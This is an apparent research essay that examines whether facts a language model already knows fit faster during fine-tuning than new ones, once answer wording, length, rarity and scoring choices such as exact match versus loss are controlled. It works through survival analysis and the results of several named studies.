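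Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi didn't need to adjust for length because the medical identifier codes in their study all have the same form. Their regression included latent knowledge and three measures of popularity. The hazard ratio was 2.72 for latent knowledge, 2.42 for the number of diseases linked to the term in a curated database, and 1.44 for how often the code appears in medical articles. The frequency of the term itself had no clear effect.

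They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but the ratios are in different units. The ratio for latent knowledge compares terms that have it with terms that don't, while the ratios for popularity are per standard deviation. The ratio between a term one standard deviation above the average number of diseases and a term one standard deviation below it is 2.42 squared, or 5.9. They also found that the ratios changed during training, so each one is an average over the run.

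A regression also depends on the assumed form of the equation. If every answer of four or more tokens is unknown, there are no known answers of that length to compare them with, but the regression will still give a result based on how length affected shorter answers. Pairing would drop the longer answers, which at least makes the lack of overlap visible.

### Why matching on popularity can go too far

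A researcher can control for several kinds of frequency, through regression or pairing, with different effects. A researcher should adjust for how often an answer occurs in the training set, which is easy to count, because repetition gives the model more training on that answer. It also makes sense to adjust for how common the name is in ordinary text, since a rare name may be harder for the model to spell.

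The second kind is hard to measure when a model's pre-training text is private. Fouilhé and colleagues instead gave the countries in their questions a word-frequency score based on web pages, Wikipedia and news. Of the 31 models, 17 relied clearly more on stored knowledge for countries with higher scores, but Qwen3-32B showed no relationship. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rarely mentioned countries well, or that the score may not reflect those models' training text. Adjusting for such a score may therefore remove less of the difference in rarity than intended.

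A subject's popularity is a more difficult case, because it is one of the main reasons a model knows a fact at all. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the correlation between a subject's popularity and correct answers ranged from about 0.1 for a small model to 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) uses popularity as a stand-in for knowledge. To collect examples of guessing, it discarded subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than 1,000 views on average, because a model had probably memorised facts about them.

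If a researcher pairs each known example with an unknown one about an equally popular subject, most pairs will come from the middle of the popularity range, because very famous subjects have few unknown examples and very obscure ones have few known examples. The known examples in these pairs may be ones that the model gets right only once in 160 attempts, and the unknown ones may be ones that it nearly knows. The gap in fitting speed would then shrink partly because the two groups differ less in how well the model knows them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that the degree of knowledge matters. Codes that the model had produced in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 epochs to learn on average, and those it had produced less often took 3.4.

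It therefore makes sense to report the gap both with and without matching on the subject's popularity. If the gap remains after matching, popularity alone can't explain it. If it disappears, familiar names may simply be easier to learn, or the known facts in the matched sample may have been hardly better known than the unknown ones. Comparing the model's accuracy before training on the known and unknown facts, in both the full and matched samples, would show how much of the difference in knowledge the matching removed.

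## Is exact match a better measure of fit than loss?

Exact match scores a freely written answer 1 if it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. It is safer than mean loss when answers share a template, because a sentence that is correct except for the name scores 0. But it penalises long names and unexpected wording, and it doesn't show progress until the whole answer is correct. It works best on short answers with only one accepted form, with the entity loss recorded alongside it.

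### Every token has to be right

Teacher forcing also gives token accuracy, the share of reference tokens that the model ranks first at their positions. Suppose the reference is "The capital of France is Paris." and a model has learned the template but would put "Lyon" in place of "Paris". It gets seven of the eight tokens right, so its token accuracy is 88%, while its exact-match score is 0. Hidden tokens like those in OpenAI's metrics would raise the token accuracy further.

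With greedy decoding, the difference between exact match and loss comes from the averaging, not from teacher forcing. If the model ranks every reference token first under teacher forcing, it will also generate the reference exactly, because each correct token gives it the right context for the next, up to and including the end marker. If it ranks any reference token lower, its generated answer departs from the reference at the first such token. Exact match without normalisation is therefore equivalent to getting every token right under teacher forcing, and a researcher can compute it in one pass without generating anything.

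If the researcher samples answers at temperature 1, the chance of an exact match is the probability the model gives to the whole reference answer, including its end marker, so exact match behaves more like the summed loss than the mean. It also still depends on the surface tokens. For example, a model that writes "Paris is the capital of France." scores 0 if the reference is a full sentence that states the same fact in different words.

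A greedy match also depends on the probabilities of the competing answers. The right name is chosen with a probability of 30% if no other name has more than 10%, but not with 45% if another name has 50%. If a model tends to answer "United States" whenever it is unsure, other countries need a fairly high probability to match. A surname competing with thousands of unlikely surnames needs much less. A threshold on the entity loss would apply the same cutoff to both.

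### Long names take longer to match

If each token independently has a 90% chance of being right, a one-token answer matches exactly 90% of the time and a five-token answer only 59% of the time.

| Chance of getting each token right | One-token answer | Three-token answer | Five-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

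The penalty is large in the middle of training and almost gone at the end, so it mainly delays long answers. If the four rows were successive epochs, the model would get one-token answers right more than two-thirds of the time from the second epoch, but would not reach that rate on five-token answers until the fourth. If unknown answers tend to be longer, this delay alone could make them look slower to fit.

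The table overstates the penalty for many real names, because later tokens are often easy to predict from the first. If a model has a 90% chance of getting the first of five tokens right and a 99% chance on each of the others, it gets the whole name right 86% of the time. It is therefore still useful, when exact match is the measure of fit, to match known and unknown answers on their summed loss, estimated from questions about other people.

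### Steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose training raises the log-odds of the right answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1 per epoch for both known and unknown examples. The known answer starts at a probability of 30% and the unknown one at 0.1%, and each has to pass 50% to become the greedy answer. The known answer passes in the first epoch and the unknown one in the seventh. Over the first six epochs, the unknown answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 29%, but its exact-match score stays at 0.

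In this invented case, the difference in fitting speed reflects a real difference in prior knowledge, but it comes entirely from the starting points. The model learns both kinds of fact at the same rate on this scale, so the difference is not evidence that new facts are harder for the model to learn.

Researchers have argued since 2023 about a similar effect in abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a threshold score can jump even when the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly, and reports that most of the curves became smooth when the three switched to continuous measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this argument as the main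 challenge to the idea that abilities emerge suddenly.

Several later studies found jumps that remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (a squared-error measure) all began to improve once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously. On addition problems, models trained from different random seeds still fell into distinct clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), which reviews the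 dispute, suggests that how a score is interpreted matters as well as its mathematical form.

These studies concern whole abilities, not single facts learned during fine-tuning. For a single example, exact match has to jump from 0 to 1 however gradually the model learns, so the jump isn't evidence of sudden learning. The entity loss at the same checkpoints would show whether the change was gradual.

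### Learning to give a short answer

A model that knows the answer still scores 0 on exact match if it replies in a sentence when the reference is a bare name. Once training on other questions teaches it to give short answers, its score on known examples goes from 0 to 1 without any new knowledge, while unknown examples stay at 0. The early rise in the known group then measures how quickly the model learns the format.

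Kaplan and colleagues interpret their results this way. Their models reached near-perfect accuracy on known training examples within one or two epochs, which they describe as learning the question-answering format. They also measured how far the model's internal representations of held-out names moved during training. The shift was about 5% within the first epoch, whether the model trained on invented place names that resembled real ones or on random identifiers. They attribute this common shift to the format.

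A partial remedy is to put solved questions in the prompt, so that the model can copy the answer format before any training. Gekhman and colleagues used four because they found that this was enough for the model to answer in the right format. Their fine-tuning prompts contained an instruction but no solved questions. By definition, the untrained model had answered each HighlyKnown example correctly with all ten sets of solved questions, so it mainly had to learn to give the same answer without them.

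A researcher can estimate the effect of format by scoring the untrained model with and without solved questions in the prompt. If it answers 95% of known examples correctly with them and 20% without, format learning could account for most of a later rise from 20% to 95%. The estimate is imperfect because solved questions convey more than the form of the reply. For example, four answers that are all counties suggest that the next answer is a county too. Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of solved questions affected the model's answers even when all the questions came from the same relation.

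*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that about 100 examples are enough to learn the format in other tasks. If that holds here, format learning probably can't explain a gap of many epochs.

### Right answers in the wrong words

Exact match rejects correct answers that use different words from the reference. Gekhman and colleagues audited 100 rejected answers, half greedy and half sampled, and found that 90 were wrong and 10 were acceptable. They thought this error rate reasonable, especially since an answer that matches is certain to be right. They also report that exact match correlated strongly with word-level F1, a score that gives partial credit for shared words.

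With a sample of only 100, the true share of acceptable answers among the rejected ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. This share alone doesn't determine what fraction of all acceptable answers exact match rejects, because that fraction also depends on how many it accepts.

*Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models know but don't express, shows how different the two figures can be. For the question "Who is [E] married to?", the researchers compared exact match with a grader, a language model that judges whether an answer is correct. They checked 135 of the answers that only the grader had accepted and found 129 correct, which gives the estimate in the second row.

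| Result for the answer | Answers | Estimated correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 669 | 669 |
| No match, but the grader accepted it | 2,887 | 2,757 |
| No match, and the grader rejected it | 311,324 | assumed to be none |

Fewer than 1% of the answers that exact match rejected were right, but it accepted only 669 of about 3,426 right answers, or 20%. Spouses are probably a difficult case, because the same person's name can appear with or without a middle name, maiden name or title. The result is still a reason not to take the 90% in the audit as the share of questions that exact match classifies correctly.

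### When the same error affects the label and the speed

Suppose the reference answer to a spouse question is "Robert J. Smith" but the model knows him as "Bob Smith". All 170 of its answers fail to match, so the example counts as unknown. During training, the model has to learn to write the reference form of this one person's name, which may take many epochs. If it does, the researcher sees an "unknown" example that was slow to fit, as expected, even though the model already knew the fact.

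Exact match both sorts the examples and measures when the model fits them, so a single odd reference answer can cause errors in both the sorting and the measurement. Together, these errors make the hypothesis look better supported than it is. This is a deduction from how the measurements work, and none of these studies has tested for it.

Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that regular mismatches in wording, such as "USA" where the reference has "United States", are rare. After fine-tuning, their models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, and the model that reached 3.2% had trained for 50 epochs on unknown examples alone. If many questions had counted as unknown because of such mismatches, fine-tuning should have taught the model the preferred form, and the score should have been much higher.

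The figure is much weaker evidence about one-off mismatches, because the researchers also used exact match to score the test. Training on other questions can't teach the model that the reference for this particular man is "Robert J. Smith", so it would keep writing "Bob Smith" and scoring 0. The audit of 100 answers does include such mismatches, but it sampled individual answers rather than questions labelled unknown. The acceptable answers could have come mostly from a few questions or from many, and some of those questions may have counted as known because another answer matched.

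Even so, one-off mismatches alone are unlikely to create a large gap. In a hypothetical case, a model fits known and truly unknown examples in 3 epochs, but takes 12 for oddly worded ones. If 10% of the examples labelled unknown are oddly worded, that group averages 3.9 epochs, a false gap of 0.9. A false gap of 7 epochs would require 78% of them to be oddly worded. The error is more serious when diagnosing single examples, because an oddly worded example's slow fit isn't averaged with the others.

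Medical codes are a useful comparison because a code such as HP:0001251 has no synonyms. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi required the correct code both to detect latent knowledge and to decide when the model had learned a term. Terms with latent knowledge took about a quarter as many epochs to learn as the others, and alternative wording can't explain that difference.

A wrong reference answer, such as a database error, causes the same double error, and accepting synonyms won't fix it. Maini, Garg and colleagues studied wrong labels, mostly in image classifiers, in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022). They mislabelled some training images and found that the time taken to learn an image often didn't show whether it was mislabelled or difficult for another reason. When they continued training on different images, the classifiers forgot the mislabelled ones first. On one dataset,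 this forgetting time detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.58–0.90 for measures taken during the original training. A similar test might reveal factual references that contradict what a language model knows, but the model might forget new facts quickly too.

### More lenient scoring

The simplest remedy is normalisation, which usually removes differences in capital letters, punctuation and articles. An alias list adds other accepted names. A substring rule accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. The table applies these rules to invented answers, with "Netherlands" as the reference answer.

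| Model's answer | Strict match | Normalised match | Normalised match with aliases | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Netherlands | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Holland | no | no | yes | no |
| It is in the Netherlands. | no | no | no | yes |
| Belgium or the Netherlands | no | no | no | yes |
| Europe | no | no | no | no |

The substring rule largely removes the delay caused by learning the answer format, because a full-sentence answer can pass before any training. But it also accepts answers that hedge by listing several names, and it would accept "Guinea-Bissau" for "Guinea". *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in 20 Indonesian languages, uses this rule for open questions. The paper suggests that even this rule might be too strict and compares it with scores from a Gemini model, but it also questions how reliable such a grader is in languages with little training data.

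Graders can recognise paraphrases that no list of accepted answers contains, and recent ones are fairly accurate. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared gpt-5-mini with a normalised string match on 128,613 answers to closed questions about medical images. The two agreed on 97.9%. One of the researchers, who was not a medical expert, checked 150 of the disagreements and found the grader right in 91.3%. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90–93% of answers from four frontier models. It marked slightly more answers correct than the annotators did for all four models, by 1.4 percentage points on average.

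A grader that accepts wrong answers could mislabel many unknown examples under Gekhman and colleagues' sorting rule, which counts an example as known if just one of 170 answers is correct. If a grader accepted 1% of wrong answers, independently each time, it would accept at least one of 170 wrong answers 82% of the time, so most unknown examples would count as known. The counts in *Inside-Out* imply a much lower rate for its grader, about 0.04%, but that would still move about 7% of unknown examples into the known group. Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer. A researcher who switches to a grader should therefore require several accepted answers before counting an example as known, or check the accepted answers by hand.

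The shared error matters less if the researcher sorts examples with a lenient rule and measures fitting with a strict one. The "Bob Smith" example would then count as known but slow to fit, so it would shrink the gap instead of enlarging it. Using the lenient rule for both would answer a different question, since a model that writes "Bob Smith" knows the fact but has not reproduced the training example.

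Loss can help explain why an example scores 0. If the loss on "Paris" after "The capital of France is" is already low, the model probably has only the format left to learn. The largest token loss, the measure from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, shows how close the model is to an exact match. Once it falls below 0.69 nats, every token in the correct answer has a probability above one half, so the greedy answer must match. The greedy answer can also match at a higher loss if each correct token is still more likely than any alternative.

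### First correct, or correct from then on?

A model can answer correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi treat the first epoch with a correct answer as the point of learning. Maini and colleagues use the earliest epoch after which the answer is always correct. They also describe a measure from earlier work that counts the epochs with a correct answer, which its proponents consider more stable. The table applies all three measures to invented examples, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

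| Example | Results over ten epochs | First correct | Correct from then on | Correct epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, with one slip | 1110111111 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Unknown, with a lucky guess | 0100000111 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Unknown, no guess | 0000111111 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Under the first-correct rule, the lucky guess makes the second example look almost as fast to learn as the known one. This happens most easily in relations with few possible answers. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right at each epoch's test, and the guesses are independent, it has a 40% chance of guessing right at least once in ten epochs. Successive checkpoints tend to give similar answers, so the real figure would be lower. But a model has almost no chance of guessing an obscure surname, so the rule still makes countries and occupations look faster to learn by comparison.

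The stricter rule removes most lucky guesses but gives too much weight to late mistakes. One mistake moves the known example from epoch 1 to epoch 5, which makes it look no faster than the third example. The result can also change if training continues, because a new mistake would move the recorded epoch later.

Many answers can switch between right and wrong even when overall accuracy barely moves. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) tracked an image classifier on 50,000 validation images and found that an average of 6,184 switched in each epoch, although the net gain between two late epochs was only 14 images. The classifier was not trained on these images, and its answers should be more stable on images it was trained on. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that training on a medical term reduced the rate at which their model got it wrong after initially identifying it correctly by about 90%. Of the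 43 terms the model identified correctly before training, it got 24 wrong at least once during the next 20 epochs.

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) defines an example as learned once the network's prediction for it no longer changes during training, even if that prediction is wrong. This definition is useful for studying when predictions settle, but it is unsuitable here because it would assign a fitting time to facts that the model never gets right.

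Gekhman and colleagues avoid choosing a definition by plotting the share of examples that the model answers correctly in each epoch. This share is at most the share answered correctly at least once by that epoch, and at least the share answered correctly from that epoch on. Plotting all three for known and unknown examples would show how much the gap between them depends on the definition.

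## Do known facts still fit faster once surface tokens are controlled?

Known facts still fit faster than unknown ones in the studies that keep stock phrases out of the comparison. Most of that speed comes from answers the model could produce before training. The model gets known questions right almost as often when they are missing from the training set as when they are in it. The best evidence that the gap remains after controlling for other differences between answers comes from medical codes, which all have the same form.

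### Stock phrases, length and rarity in the original result

Stock phrases can't be the main cause of the gap in fitting speed that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their reference answers were bare names, they counted an example as fitted only if the model's answer matched exactly, and they took the same share of unknown examples from every relation. The only surface token left to learn was the end marker, which the model was trained to produce in every example.

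Length alone is also an unlikely cause. At the best stopping point, the model had fitted most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Suppose those shares were 80% and 10%, and the known names averaged two tokens. If each token is independently right or wrong, the model gets 89% of the tokens in known names right. At that accuracy, the unknown names would have to be about 21 tokens long for only 10% of them to match exactly.

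Rarity is harder to rule out. If the unknown names averaged four tokens, a 10% match rate would mean that the model got 56% of their tokens right. Unusual spellings might account for part of the drop from 89%. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how quickly the model fitted rare names attached to facts it knew, which Gekhman and colleagues don't report.

### Known facts that the model never trained on

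Held-out known facts are facts the model knew before fine-tuning that the researcher keeps out of the training set. They show how much of a fast fit comes from training on the example itself. If the model answers held-out known questions as well as the ones it was trained on, training on those questions added little.

The test set in the original experiment allows a rough version of this check. After training on a natural mix of the four categories, the model correctly answered about 64% of the known test questions (pooling the three known categories) and 1.8% of the unknown ones. It hadn't trained on any of these questions, so slower learning of long names during training can't have caused the gap of about 62 points.

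This is partly circular, because the same exact-match test had sorted the questions into known and unknown. Recording that known training examples fit early largely repeats that test after the model has learned how to reply.

The role of format learning is clearer in a model that Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown examples. At its best stopping point, it correctly answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions, compared with 98.7% for a model trained only on HighlyKnown examples. The unknown examples taught it to reply with a bare name, but they couldn't have taught it those answers. This check only works early in training, because by epoch 50, after the model had memorised the unknown examples, its score on HighlyKnown questions had fallen to 55.8%.

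A model learns more than format from other examples. On MaybeKnown test questions, the model trained on unknown examples scored 52.9% and one trained on MaybeKnown examples scored 69.9%, although both had been trained on thousands of bare-name answers. For facts that a model recalls less reliably, the kind of facts it is trained on seems to matter, even when the test facts are not among them.

### The same experiment on Qwen and Llama models

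Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with three models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and included held-out known facts from the start. They report most of their figures for the smallest model. To sort the questions, they prompted each model 20 times per question, with three randomly chosen questions and their answers as examples in each prompt. They kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown questions and sampled 8,000 of each for training. The held-out known facts were HighlyKnown questions from the development set about the same relations.

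During the first one or two epochs, accuracy on the known training examples rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy on the held-out known facts peaked at 93%. The model began to learn the unknown facts only after that. As it learned them, its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. Without the unknown examples, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed stable. The larger models followed the same pattern, reaching 97–98% on known training examples and ending at 85–86% on held-out ones.

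They also trained only some of the model's weights and froze the rest. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and appear to store many facts.

| Weights trained | Training set | Known, trained | Known, held out | Unknown, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known and unknown | 99.0% | 78.0% | 94.6% |
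| Feed-forward only | Known and unknown | 99.7% | 78.2% | 94.1% |
| Attention only | Known and unknown | 94.6% | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| All | Known only | 99.9% | 95.8% | – |

The attention-only run is the most informative about fitting speed. The model got 94.6% of the known training examples right while learning almost none of the unknown facts, so by the usual criterion only the known examples had "fitted". But it also got 93.1% of the known facts right without training on them. Training on the particular known facts could therefore account for only about 1.5 points of the 93.6-point gap between known and unknown examples. The rest required only that the model already had the answers and could give them in the right form.

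In ordinary training, the contribution is somewhat larger but still small. When accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%, accuracy on the trained known facts was a few points higher. In the run without unknown examples, the difference was 4.1 points.

The appendices are inconsistent about the attention result. According to one, training the whole attention block fails to prevent forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one of its weight matrices. But in the detailed table for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training the whole block gives 93.1% on held-out facts, and training single matrices gives 90.1–92.7%. The inference about format learning depends only on the table's figures, though it would be good to see them repeated on the larger models.

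### How much format was there to learn?

If fast fitting combines stored knowledge with format learning, how much each contributes depends on how well the model answered before fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues are unclear about this. In the main text, they say the model learns the question-answering format in the first epochs. In an appendix, they describe the fall in held-out accuracy to about 80% as a drop of 13 points from the level before fine-tuning. Taken literally, that means the model started at 93% and had almost nothing left to learn about the format.

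In another experiment with a clearer starting point, they trained the same small Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and tested it on 229 facts that it knew well. It answered 82% of them correctly before training, so most of the facts needed no fitting. Accuracy peaked at 87% after three epochs, so learning how to reply could have added only about five points here.

Measuring once per epoch hides most of this. With 16,000 examples in batches of 16, an epoch takes 1,000 steps, compared with about 48 in the original experiment. If 100 examples are enough to learn a format, as *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found on other tasks, the model would have learned it within the first seven steps. A measurement at step 1,000 can't show whether the model got a known example right from the start, got it right once it learned the format, or had to train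 on that example first.

### Did the known and unknown groups match?

Kaplan and colleagues don't report matching the two groups on relation or answer length. They used four relations: the country a place is in, the capital of a place, the language of a creative work, and its country of origin. They chose these partly because the small Qwen model knew more than 30% of the answers well. The table shows the share of each relation's development-set questions that fell into each of the two categories they used.

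| Relation | HighlyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a place | 41.3% | 7.9% |
| Capital of a place | 50.7% | 35.6% |
| Language of a work | 42.0% | 7.9% |
| Country of origin of a work | 51.1% | 11.2% |

Capitals have by far the largest share of unknown questions. If the four relations are about the same size and the researchers drew the examples at random, capitals would make up 57% of the unknown group and 27% of the known one. Half of the known answers would be countries, compared with 31% of the unknown answers, and countries repeat many times in the training set.

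Balancing the relations may not have been possible. If each relation had 8,000 training questions, roughly as many as the largest in the original experiment, these rates would yield only about 5,000 unknown questions in total. An appendix describes the training set as the "8K" setting with a 50/50 mix, so it may have had 4,000 examples of each kind. An epoch would then take 500 steps, which is still too long to separate format learning from anything else.

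Even a badly unbalanced mix of relations is unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose the model had 97% of the known examples right after two epochs. If every error was on a capital, it would still have at least 89% of the known capitals right. If it had learned unknown capitals equally fast, these alone would have brought accuracy on the unknown group to about 50%. But the model was only beginning to learn unknown facts at that point, so known capitals must have fitted much faster than unknown ones. This argument doesn't rule out differences between names within a relation. The name of a country's capital may well be shorter and more common than that of an obscure district's main town.

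Kaplan and colleagues also ran an experiment that could have directly tested whether the form of a name affects fitting speed. They invented places and assigned each one a country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In one version they also varied the answers, using real countries, invented country names or random labels. The model couldn't have known any of these facts, so differences in speed would have to come from the names.

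The model eventually learned all the new facts in every condition, even when there were a million of them. The researchers compared how much it forgot about real places, which was up to 41 points when the new places had realistic names and about 4 or less when they had random identifiers. They don't report how many epochs each condition took. The conditions could have reached the same final accuracy at very different speeds, so the experiment doesn't show whether a realistic name is easier to learn than a random string.

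### Medical codes of uniform form

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi avoided most of the problems with names by teaching a model the identifier codes of medical terms. They took 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of 18,961 signs and symptoms of disease. Each term's code is "HP:" followed by seven digits, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The answers all belong to one relation, have the same length and contain no stock phrases.

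Before fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers sampled 50 answers per term at temperature 1.0. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was correct. They then trained the model with LoRA for 20 epochs, tested it with greedy decoding after each epoch, and recorded the first epoch in which it gave the right code for each term.

Lucky guesses should have little effect on the latent-knowledge label. If the model guessed evenly among all the codes, 50 guesses per term would include the correct code for only about two of the 800 terms. A real model would favour codes it has seen often, so terms with common codes would get more lucky hits.

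Terms with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn, and the others took 11.4. These epochs aren't comparable with those in the other studies, because each term had five versions of the prompt and the model saw every code five times per epoch. The averages are equivalent to about 15 and 57 presentations of the fact.

The codes still contain something like a template, since all begin with "HP:" and many of the digits after it are zeros. Seven free digits would carry 16.1 nats of information, but picking one of 18,961 codes takes only 9.9, so at least 6.3 nats of the digits are predictable from the list alone. A mean loss over the whole code would fall quickly as the model learned the prefix. Learning the prefix alone doesn't raise exact match, because the model has to produce every digit. The prefix is also the same for both groups.

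### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Some terms never reached a correct answer during the 20 epochs, so a simple average of the times would leave out the slowest ones. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. Here a term "survives" for as long as the model has not learned its code. The standard estimate of the surviving share, due to Kaplan and Meier, is

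$$S(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of terms still unlearned at the start of epoch $i$ and $d_i$ is the number that the model learns in that epoch. The share learned by epoch $t$ is $F(t) = 1 - S(t)$. By epoch 20 it had reached 71.9% for all terms together.

The slope of $F$ gives the share of terms learned per epoch. It peaked at 21.1% in epoch 2 for terms with latent knowledge and at 9.7% in epoch 4 for the others. By epoch 10 it had fallen to zero for the first group, because the model had almost none of those terms left to learn. The hazard is a fairer comparison because it is calculated only over the terms not yet learned.

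The researchers give the hazard ratio for latent knowledge as 2.6 in the text and 2.72 in their table, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.98 to 3.73. If the ratio stayed at 2.72 throughout, the surviving shares would be related by

$$S_{\text{latent}}(t) = S_{\text{other}}(t)^{2.72}$$

After 20 epochs, 30.3% of the terms without latent knowledge were still unlearned. From this, the formula predicts that about 4% of the terms with latent knowledge would be unlearned, but the measured share was 1.6%. The two figures agree only roughly because the ratio also adjusts for popularity.

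A standard test rejected the assumption that the ratio is constant (proportional hazards) in all of their models. The model had learned nearly all the latent terms by epoch 10, so the average ratio of 2.72 mainly describes the first half of training.

The regression adjusts for three measures of popularity. One of them, the frequency of the code in medical articles, corresponds to how common an answer is in ordinary text. Its hazard ratio of 1.44 is uncertain (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93). With all three measures held fixed, latent knowledge still had a hazard ratio of 2.72, which is direct evidence that the gap doesn't come only from familiar answers being easier to write.

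### Inconsistencies in the medical-code results

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi report two different pairs of final figures. The caption of their learning curves gives 98.4% of terms learned with latent knowledge and 69.7% without it, while the discussion gives 100% and 60%. The caption's figures fit the other results better. If the model had latent knowledge of 62 of the 800 terms, learning 61 of them and 514 of the others would give 98.4%, 69.7% and the overall 71.9%. To match that overall figure, the discussion's percentages would require latent knowledge of about 30% of the terms, and the overall average time would then be about 9 epochs instead of the reported 10.8.

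So the fast group was probably small, and some of its terms may have needed no learning. The untrained model already gave the right code for 22 terms. The researchers say they removed these from the analysis at epoch 0, but they report an average of 1.0 epochs, with an error of 0.4, for the terms with the most latent knowledge. An average of 1.0 with any variation requires some values below 1, so some terms must have counted as learned at epoch 0. Even if all 22 were in the group of 62 and counted as zero, the other 40 would average 4.5 epochs, which is still far below 11.4.

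The paper doesn't state how the slower average, 11.4 epochs, treats terms that the model never learned. If each counts as 20 epochs, a common convention, the terms without latent knowledge that the model did learn took about 7.7 epochs on average. Part of the difference between 2.9 and 11.4 would then come from terms whose codes the model never learned within the run.

The researchers also trained the model on codes for 400 terms from a second ontology, the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, and tested it on 400 held-out terms. Of the 379 held-out terms that the model got wrong at first, it got 22 right at some point during the 20 epochs. Nearly all of these 22 were among the 40 or so terms with latent knowledge. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge was 13.67, with a wide confidence interval of 4.39 to 42.59.

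So at most 55% of the held-out terms with latent knowledge became correct, compared with 98.4% of the latent terms in the phenotype set that the model trained on. The two sets differ, but the contrast with the 93% that Kaplan and colleagues found for HighlyKnown facts makes sense. A fact that the model produces every time needs only the right form of reply, while one that turns up in a few samples out of 50 usually needs practice as well. When the model quickly fits one of these rarely produced facts, it is really learning that example, helped by what it had stored.

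### What each study corrected for

Zucchet and colleagues controlled wording most tightly, because they drew the attributes of new and familiar invented people at random from the same lists. Their model was still slow to start learning about new people. Adding more new people worsened the loss of earlier knowledge, and mixing familiar people back into the training set partly prevented that loss. The model's attention patterns stayed stable, which suggests the delay didn't come from losing the ability to look people up.

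So models learn new facts slowly even when the answers have the same form and rarity. But the experiment provides no gap in epochs to compare with the others, because in the runs that mixed in familiar people, the researchers measured how much earlier knowledge the model lost and recovered, not how long each group took to fit.

| Study | Stock phrases excluded | Relations balanced | Length matched | Rarity controlled | Known and unknown in one run |
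|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | yes | yes | not reported | no | yes |
| Kaplan and colleagues | yes | not reported | not reported | no | yes |
| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | yes | one relation | yes | by regression | yes |
| Zucchet and colleagues | scored attribute tokens only | yes | by random assignment | by random assignment | in some runs |

A short search found no study that reports the gap both with and without a correction for surface tokens. Without both figures from the same training run, we can't tell what fraction of a published gap is due to wording. All four studies removed stock phrases by design, so they show that a gap remains, but not how much larger or smaller it would have been with full-sentence answers.

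Two studies came close to having the necessary data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B that replaced the known examples of one relation with unknown ones and left the other relations unchanged. Learning curves from runs with and without this replacement would compare known and unknown facts within a single relation, but the reported results concern hallucination. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) compares Llama and Mistral models fine-tuned on known or unknown facts. It reports their accuracy at early stopping and at convergence, but not when they fitted each example.

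The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make. Kaplan and colleagues have released their code and dataset-building scripts, and their main model has only 1.5 billion parameters. A researcher could put the same answers into a sentence template, retrain the model, and use the saved checkpoints to measure the gap by mean loss, by loss on the name alone, and by exact match.
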